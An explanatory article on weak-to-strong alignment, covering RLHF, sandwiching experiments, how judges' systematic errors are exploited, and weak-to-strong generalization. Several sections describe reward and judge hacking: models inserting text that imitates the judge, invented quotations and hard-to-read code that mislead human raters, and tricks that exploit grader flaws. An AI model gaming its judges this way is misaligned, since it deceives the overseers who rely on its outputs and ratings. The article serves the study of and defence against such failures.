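# Weak-to-strong alignment: training a model that knows more than its human judges

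## The problem of judging a model that knows more than its raters

Weak-to-strong alignment is the task of training an AI model to produce good output when the people judging that output know less about the work than the model does. The problem arises because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly on human judgments. Those judgments are reliable only when the judges can tell good output from bad.

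Suppose a judge has to choose the better of two programs that a model wrote for the same request. Only one has a neat layout and a confident explanation, and the judge relies on that difference because they can't tell from reading the code whether either program runs. If the programs are small, the judge could run both. But much of what models now write either can't be tested this way or is slow and expensive to test, so the judge's choice depends on appearances.

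### How a choice trains a model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Judges then compare pairs of the model's outputs and pick the one they prefer in each pair. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a judge would score an output. The original model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

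The reward model usually rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for A gives about 0.88. Training looks for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. The formula does not include whether the program runs. If judges regularly prefer neat programs that crash, neatness gets a high score, and the reward model then rewards it in thousands of programs that no person has read. The result can resemble lying without any intent to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) pointed out that a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

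### The Institute's formulation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, defines this as a research problem in *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda. The definition includes several conditions, each of which rules something out.

The problem arises only when the model's outputs, whether text, code or actions, have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at the time. This quality is the ground truth. For example, whether a program does what the request asked doesn't depend on what the judge believes. Matters of pure taste, such as preferring the shorter of two poems, are excluded because there is no fact for the judge to get wrong.

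One or more raters state their preferences about the outputs, sometimes with a level of confidence ("the left one, and I am 80% sure"). The training signal therefore has to come from people, although in many experiments a weaker model replaces them. This excludes tasks where a rule supplies the reward. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) still does not use it as a case study, because winning and losing already provide an exact signal.

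One condition of the problem is that the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. This excludes ordinary quality control, where a master checks an apprentice's work and mistakes come from haste. The comparison is only with the raters, so a model that knows more contract law than the shop assistant rating it meets the condition even if a solicitor would catch its errors.

Raters may have one or more AI assistants, but the assistants must also know less than the model in training. Otherwise, raters could hand the judging to a stronger AI, and someone would then have to ask who had checked that AI. Raters can still use the strong model's knowledge, but they can't take what it says on trust. UK AISI lists among its open questions whether raters do better when they can question the strong model, or when one copy of it points out flaws in another copy's arguments.

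Finally, the problem concerns only judgements used to align the model. In training, a mistaken judgement changes what the model produces next, so the judges then evaluate output that their own mistakes helped shape.

Under these conditions, the Institute asks how to get outputs that are "ultimately good rather than bad". It treats this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules can lead people with different information and interests to a good result. It also asks which cognitive and social processes make the task harder or easier, and gives representative democracy as a special case.

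### Scalable oversight and some neighbouring problems

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for the problem of supervising a system when human attention is limited. One of its proposed experiments gives a learning system its reward on a random 10% of attempts and measures whether it learns nearly as fast as with full reward. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This second problem is the one that matters for weak-to-strong alignment.

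Reviewers who understand the work can still have too much of it to read. A senior engineer might be able to check any one of a thousand code changes, but not all of them by Friday. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect this problem to come before a lack of expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the paper warns that volume may overwhelm reviewers long before the output passes expert understanding. Ten more engineers would solve the Friday problem, but adding judges who cannot read code would not make up for missing expertise. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but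 consider it a fundamental problem that people give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and extended time.

A shortage of human time can leave a model with a judge that lacks expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that careful human oversight of every action would cost too much, so developers usually delegate most of it to a cheaper AI judge. That judge will typically be weaker than the system it oversees, which brings back the problem of judging a model that knows more than its rater.

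Judges can also disagree because their values differ. Suppose a woman asks whether to give up her job and nurse her father, and two judges who know every relevant fact read the same accurate answer. They may still disagree about whether it is good advice. Teaching them more would not settle this, and Irving and Askell expect such disagreements to persist even after ideal reflection. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues accordingly separate the question of what AI should be aligned to from the question of how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones.

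A model may also give bad answers because it lacks the knowledge to give good ones. If its training data never described a rare disease, better judging will not enable it to diagnose the disease. As a working test, Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but still does badly when simply asked. Cotra's example was GPT-3, an early large language model that had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies but answered health questions like a random internet user.

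### Whether there is always a ground truth

The formulation leans heavily on the existence of a ground truth, and the strain shows when the effects of advice come late. Even a delay of minutes matters. Liang and colleagues ran an online study with 200 people who shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot to find out which products met it. Participants rated the service once they had decided, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement before everyone rated it again. One chatbot had learned from ratings that evaluators gave on the spot. It scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards. Another had learned from ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome, and its score barely moved, from 3.69 to 3.71. (The evaluators during training were themselves a language model,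 so the human evidence concerns the finished chatbots.)

In that study the ground truth was a single fact, and the buyers soon learned it. But if a model tells a forty-year-old how to invest for retirement, the client will see only one outcome, decades later, and never the outcome of following the rival advice. Sound advice can also end badly in a market crash, and foolish advice can turn out well. The condition therefore holds only if the quality of advice means the result one should have expected given what was knowable at the time. That expected result is a fact of a kind, though nobody will observe it directly. Somebody still has to decide whether a good result means a larger income at seventy or an earlier retirement, which is a question of values.

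*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. On crisp tasks, such as a mathematical proof, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves. The best available judges were wrong about it until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced a correction. A ground truth can therefore exist without any reliable judge of it, and in that case there is no way to check, at the time, whether a method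 of supervision has worked.

For questions that mix fact and value, Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer as the one a person would give if they had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell concede that it may not be well defined for real people, so the ground-truth condition is a debatable assumption for such questions.

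### From social science to a research agenda

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (Irving and Askell, 2019) contributed much to the study of judges as a part of AI safety. It argues that if developers align AI by asking people questions, alignment depends partly on the quality of their answers, which only experiments on people can measure. Even when a right answer exists, a judge may miss it because of bias, missing domain knowledge or the amount of thinking required. The paper also argues that these experiments can begin before better AI systems exist, with people playing the part of the AI, which would make the work a matter for social scientists.

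Irving now works at the Institute, where the programme has money and staff. In May 2025 UK AISI published details of its alignment agenda, which named systematic human error as an open problem and invited cognitive scientists to collaborate. The Alignment Project, a funding programme, followed in July. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, the 60 successful ones are in fields including cognitive science, and total funding has reached £27 million. Voudouris and colleagues, two of whom also work at the Institute, then organised a half-day workshop for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. They argue that cognitive scientists have studied judgement for decades but have had little influence on how developers build AI. Besides raising the target of alignment and the supervision of stronger agents,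 they ask the field how dealing with AI changes people's values and what human feedback measures.

### Sandwiching: testing while experts still exist

If nobody can tell good output from bad, experiments can't show whether a method of supervision worked. Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model with the technique being tested, and the experts take no part until they check the result at the end. In the full version that Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied, the experts compare it with a model aligned under their own supervision, and the researchers revise the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, without the experts.

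Bowman and colleagues tried a reduced version with a chatbot as the model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which draws on school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. They had five minutes with each story, too little time to read it all. Their average accuracy was as follows.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
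| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who questioned an unreliable model did better than either people or the model alone. The experiment was small, with five participants per collection, and the researchers left out one from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors of a stronger model would not. The experiment shows that non-experts can get better answers by questioning a model, but it did not test whether training the model on those answers would improve it.

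Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied the design to software. A user with a vague idea for a website supervises a model that writes the detailed requirements, and the score is the share of the user's real requirements that the document meets. The model either asked the user nothing, held an open-ended conversation, or broke the job into a tree of small decisions and asked the user to select or rank options. In the tree condition, the user could also answer "don't know". The scores for the three conditions, in that order, were 0.46, 0.36 and 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.60, 0.57 and 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-ended conversation scored lower than no conversation with both models, and the tree's advantage was much smaller with Claude. A language model played the user in these trials and another did the scoring, though the researchers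 checked the simulated user against real ones.

Sandwiching has a weakness that better experiments will not remove. UK AISI warns that tasks experts can check may be unusually easy to supervise, so testing on them may miss the failures that matter. Cotra hopes that a technique that works in several domains, and for people at several levels of skill, will keep working once the model surpasses the best expert, but is openly unsure. Bowkis and colleagues add research problems solved after the model's training data ends, whose known answers can be used to check the model without an expert on call.

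These experiments also suggest a claim to test with human judges, that the difficulty of supervision depends on how the judging is done as well as on the size of the gap between model and judge. Zhou and colleagues kept the model and the user the same and changed only the questioning, and the results moved in both directions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games with a similar result. At a fixed gap in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, the success rate varied by game and was highest in debate. In every game, it fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

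## Random, shared and exploitable errors in human judgement

Counting judges' mistakes is a poor way to compare them for training. Two judges who each get 30% of outputs wrong can produce very different models, depending on which outputs they get wrong and whether the model can learn to produce more outputs like those.

A random error depends on nothing about the output except whether it is good or bad. A judge who knows the right answer but sometimes presses the wrong button makes random errors. A systematic error depends on something else about the output, such as its layout or subject, so the judge repeats it whenever that feature returns, and other judges may share it. An exploitable error is a systematic error that the model can learn in training to trigger, by producing the feature that causes it. These definitions follow Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of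 58 studies of automatic marking in AI training. The survey concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. It mostly covers programs and AI judges that mark mathematics and code, but the definitions apply equally to people.

### Two judges with the same error rate

Suppose Anna and Ben compare pairs of programs, and in each pair one program works and the other has a bug. Anna always spots the bug, but a random slip reverses 30% of her choices. Ben makes no random slips, but he misses bugs in tidily formatted code. The faulty program is the tidier one in 30% of the pairs, and he always picks it in those pairs, so both judges are right 70% of the time.

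Suppose a learner has unlimited labels from each of them. Anna prefers the working program 70% of the time on any given pair, which in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the working program a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, in every pair. From her labels, the learner learns that working programs are better. From Ben's, it learns that a tidy program with a bug beats an untidy one that works. This accurately describes Ben's preferences, so more labels from him only reinforce it.

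Adding judges also reduces errors like Anna's but not errors like Ben's. If 25 people vote on each pair, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time when they make slips like Anna's, but still wrong on 30% of pairs when they share Ben's blind spot.

A similar calculation works for judges who accept or reject single outputs. Let a be the share of bad outputs they accept by chance, and b the share of good outputs they reject by chance. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a good output earns 1 − b on average and a bad one earns a, so the advantage of good output is

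(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If both rates are 30%, the advantage falls from 1 to 0.4. Learning slows down but still favours good output. Training favours bad output only when the two rates add up to more than 100%.

Experiments largely support this. In one experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Reward models also tolerate random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still scored 0.757 on a benchmark when half its training labels were arbitrary, and it fell to about chance (0.532) only when all of them were. But another model in the survey collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of its rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

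Some systematic errors do little harm. A judge who marks every output one point too high still ranks them in the same order, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* found almost no loss from a systematic shift in the ratings. Errors that favour some outputs over others can do damage even when they are small. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how raters' condition at the time affects their choices, considers two answers that raters would otherwise choose equally often. If the bias leads raters to choose one of them 53% of the time, that answer gains a lead of 0.12 points, and more labels from raters in the same condition will not remove it.

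Published error rates for real preference data rarely show which kind of error is present. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a commonly used set of human comparisons, are noisy, compared with under 4% in another set, HelpSteer. A developer could largely ignore the noisy labels in HH-RLHF if they were all slips like Anna's, but the 39% figure doesn't show whether they are.

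### Errors that a model can bring about

Selection makes a rare error common. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong but irresistible to the judge, who prefers them to anything else. A judge who sees one answer has a 2% chance of meeting such an error. If the model writes 50 answers and the judge picks a favourite, the error wins whenever the batch contains at least one. The chance that all 50 answers are free of it is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the judge picks an irresistible wrong answer about 64% of the time. With 10 answers the figure is 18%, and with 200 it is 98%. The judge has not become any less able. (The sum assumes that the 2% applies to every question. If these answers cluster on a few questions, the overall figure is lower.)

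In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the model picked its favourite of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

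Reinforcement learning repeats this selection round after round. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns this way to win approval through a judge's errors instead of through good output. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that marked arithmetic and trained models on its marks. When the program wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model dropped the format and ended up about as good as with error-free marks. Wrong acceptances did more lasting harm. In separate conditions, the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" or any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with error-free marks, 64.3% with the "Certainly" rule and 0.6% with the "python"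 rule. A correct answer can begin with "Certainly", so the model kept doing the arithmetic. With the "python" rule, it learned to write Python code with an arbitrary number as the result and stopped doing the arithmetic. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

The mild effect of wrong rejections may not carry over to human judges. The arithmetic model could change its format and still give the right number. But if a judge rejects the right answer itself because of a false belief, the model can win approval only by giving a wrong answer.

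Training can reinforce a pattern that exploits a judge's flaw only if the model also produces that pattern. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The models in the study wrote 256 answers per training step, so a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only one in a thousand answers would be rewarded about 0.2 times per step, while one accepted 60% of the time that appears in 4% of answers would be rewarded about 6 times. Choosing the flaw with the highest product correctly predicted the first one exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, compared with six when using the judge's acceptance rate alone.

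The researchers had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training, because without them it exploited nothing in 300 steps. The model used the tricks successfully only on problems it found hard. Few honest answers earned a reward there, so a single accepted trick had more influence on training. In weak-to-strong alignment, the task is hard for the judge but not necessarily for the model, so this part of the finding applies only where the task is hard for both.

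### The experiment with human judges

In an often-cited experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested judge hacking on people. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describes training small language models, now long out of date, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story from QuALITY and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

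For the stories, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements on this task, and the other was trained on the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests of their own. New judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 story judges had three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

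| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

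Correctness barely changed after training, so people were approving more answers even though the answers were no better. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. The model's arguments contained invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests people wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

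Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories. They fixed the set-up with the general reward and switched to a newer model, and accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return, so the original result also depended on something besides the cuts. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

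In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replies that cutting long inputs is common practice, and that real judges don't have time to check a long text either. The second point is fair for weak-to-strong alignment, where the judge is supposed to lack information. But the model is supposed to have that information, and here it was mostly guessing. The story results therefore show that people can be misled by a model whose training rewarded persuasion when it had little chance of being right, but not that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. The programming results are somewhat more reliable because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, though a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

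### What sets the pace

More recent measurements mostly use AI judges, which makes long training runs affordable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a smaller Google model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert remarks imitating the judge, and about 90% of its outputs contained them by 30% of the way through training. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fifty words, reward hacking developed faster.

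That last result has two possible explanations, because a weaker judge both makes more errors and is further behind the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the effect of the judge's capability from that of the gap between judge and model. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on school mathematics, in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges saw each solution without the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. During training, they accepted more answers in every combination where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of them. When correct marks were used as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller one still showed no clear gain, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

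Wang measured the depth of hacking as the rise in a judge's acceptance of wrong answers, as a share of the largest rise possible. Hacking tended to be shallower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, with a correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and compatible with zero. Size alone did not guarantee a good judge, since depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers.

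The clearest comparison of speed counts against the gap between judge and model as the main explanation. The 0.5-billion model, whose judge was about six times its size, reached the halfway mark in about 26 steps. The 1.5-billion model, which had a better judge about five times its size, took about 90. If the gap were the main factor, the first model should have taken at least as long as the second. However, Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's capability.

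Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model being trained. The only smaller one solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about judges who know less than the model. It does suggest that a developer should measure how well a judge tells good output from bad on the task at hand, since neither the judge's size nor its lead over the model is a safe substitute.

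Its examples also show that a successful hack can look like an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the study accepted the answer.

### Why the way people judge matters

The argument for studying human judgement as part of AI training has three premises: people's errors follow patterns, training makes a model reproduce the patterns that win approval, and approval then diverges from quality. If all three hold, the habits of thought behind the errors help determine the model's behaviour. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would then not help, so a developer would have to change how people judge.

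UK AISI lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of patterned error. If these errors differed from person to person, they would cancel out in a large pool of raters, like Anna's slips. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth. If only the truth had linked their verdicts, the correlation between two judges would have been about 0.49 squared, or 0.24. It was actually 0.63, so the judges must have shared much of their error. They were ten students with similar training, however, and a more varied group might share less. A later section covers how far a panel's errors overlap.

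One objection to the second premise is that honest work is often the easier way to win approval. The repaired version of Wen's experiment and the early rise in accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' runs both suggest this. Training may also fail to find many of the judge's flaws. Before Lyu and colleagues planted their tricks, only 19 of some 175,000 answers from their model contained any of them. But once the model's good answers are better than the judge can recognise, further honest improvement earns no extra reward, while a more persuasive mistake still does.

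If approval diverges from quality, a developer might still be able to stop training before quality falls. But Kenton and colleagues point out that without ground truth nobody can tell when quality peaks, because the reward keeps rising afterwards. In Wang's experiments, there was hardly any peak. A developer could choose the stopping point using tasks with known answers and apply it to other tasks, but that works only if reward hacking starts at the same time on both. It may not, because tasks with known answers may be easier to judge.

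Bringing in fresh judges at the end is another possible safeguard, but it catches only some errors. Wen's human judges were fresh in this sense, since they had taken no part in the training. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts until it accepted 94% of its answers, of which 20% were correct, and then showed the wrong ones to judges from other developers. One judge accepted 57% of them, compared with 48% of wrong answers from before the training, and another accepted 92%, up from 76%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained against a judge that could reason at length learned to write outputs that deceived other AI judges on a popular benchmark. But the errors that got past Wang's weakest Qwen judge rarely got past a judge from another developer.

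The most practical objection is that developers can find the errors and retrain the judge on them. Lyu and colleagues tested a simple version of this by blocking a flaw with a fixed rule and repeating the run. In the two runs where they blocked the first flaw the model had exploited, the model exploited another one, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Repeated repairs could still succeed. One of their judges accepted almost none of the tricks, and no model exploited it. But that judge had the correct answer to compare with, and the tricks were crude, such as a lone bracket in place of an answer. A blocking rule can't catch a fluent solution with a wrong sum in its last line, because somebody has to check the sum to find the error.

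Zhou got good results by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge, which could solve 93% of the problems by itself, accepted 1.2% of wrong answers under this rule, against 72% when its instructions only told it to recompute. On the coding problems, the same rule made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A person judging work beyond their ability is in much the same position as that small judge.

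## What a strong model learns from weak labels

Ben, the judge who misses bugs in tidy code, would pass his preference on to any learner with unlimited labels from him. A real strong model gets a limited number of labels and already knows a lot about code. When researchers train such a model on a weaker supervisor's labels, it often becomes more accurate than the supervisor, even though nobody tells it which labels are wrong. They call this weak-to-strong generalization. The strong model is the student, and the supervisor is usually a smaller model standing in for a human judge.

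The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75% after training on the supervisor's labels. The student has gained 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

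PGR also counts whatever the student could do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a student that answered 73.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly with no training on the task. Its supervisor scored 43.1% and its ceiling was 81.2%, which gives the untrained student a PGR of 0.81. When the paper measured improvement from the untrained student's score instead, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only 12% of what was possible.

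### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels to make a supervisor, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, now several generations old. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, but by how much depended on the task.

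| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Best move in a chess puzzle | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to ordinary training on human feedback. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks. They raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student on the text of the conversations without the preferences. The labels treated as correct in this task were people's choices, so a high score means agreement with the raters, who may have misjudged the answers.

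For the language tasks, the most effective change was an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary training, the loss is a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the weak label. The new loss adds a penalty for moving away from the student's own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the weak label) + α × (distance from the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

The weight α starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. This is the same as training on a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the weak label gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1 (yes). With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student down towards 0.3, but the mixed target makes it slightly more confident.

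Adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confident answers raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The term strengthens wrong answers as much as right ones, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor.

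### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A forum post with the same title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student model to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn most of the typos, because they are ungrammatical, so the reader learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Likewise, a student model inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest.

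Burns and colleagues compared students trained on labels with the same error rate but different errors. In a simplified setup, they built supervisors that used only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and it ended up hardly better than its supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they made the labels wrong on the longest questions, and the student picked up that pattern quickly.

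*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a related explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can train on labels that are 70% accurate and reach 75%. This is possible if the student and the model that produced the labels have different knowledge. The student picks up some of the missing knowledge from the labels and keeps some of its own correct answers where the labels are wrong.

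Pretraining matters because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that a student learns a simple pattern that fits its labels, and that the correct concept may be simpler for the student than the supervisor's misunderstanding. This would explain why extra training on the conversations helped with reward modelling, since it made the subject more familiar to the student before the student saw any weak labels.

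More weak labels can make the student worse. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. With unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student reproduce the supervisor exactly, bringing the PGR to 0. The forum post therefore proposes capping the total influence of the weak labels, so that each new label counts for less.

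One finding against this worry is that larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. According to the forum post, this trend should reverse once the student is strong enough to model the supervisor in detail, much as a modern computer needs far more processing power to run an old video game than the original console had.

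### Accuracy does not settle a supervisor's worth

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. In the simplest case,

student's error = A + E

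where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels, and E is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. These figures would arise, for instance, if A were 2 and the supervisor's error had two separate parts, of size 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the smaller part ends up at 2 + 1, and one that can represent only the larger part at 2 + 4.

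A developer might hope to find the best supervisor by comparing the labels of several supervisors on a large number of outputs. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which this can't work. Each output has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Two supervisors score every output as follows:

first supervisor = 2u + z + v

second supervisor = −2u + z − v

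The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The true score is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other. The outputs, the labels and the trained students are the same in both worlds, so a developer who sees only these can't tell which world they are in.

Suppose the developer trains the student on a weighted average of the labels, with weight w on the first supervisor and 1 − w on the second. The student then learns 2(2w − 1)u + z. The best coefficient of u is 1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second, so the best w is 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. The student's error is 2 with the right weights and 3 with the other world's weights. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that no method without trusted labels can guarantee a lower error.

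A few trusted labels can settle the choice. Here, the true scores in the two worlds are always opposites, so a single correct label shows which world it is. In more realistic cases, the labels are noisy and there are more possibilities, but the expected loss from choosing poor weights still shrinks in proportion to the number of trusted labels. The developer needs more labels when there are more supervisors, but not when the student is more complex. A set of labels far too small to train the student may therefore be enough to choose its supervisors. However, labels collected at random may miss rare kinds of output, and more unlabelled data won't correct for that.

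These results are for linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors show such a mismatch.

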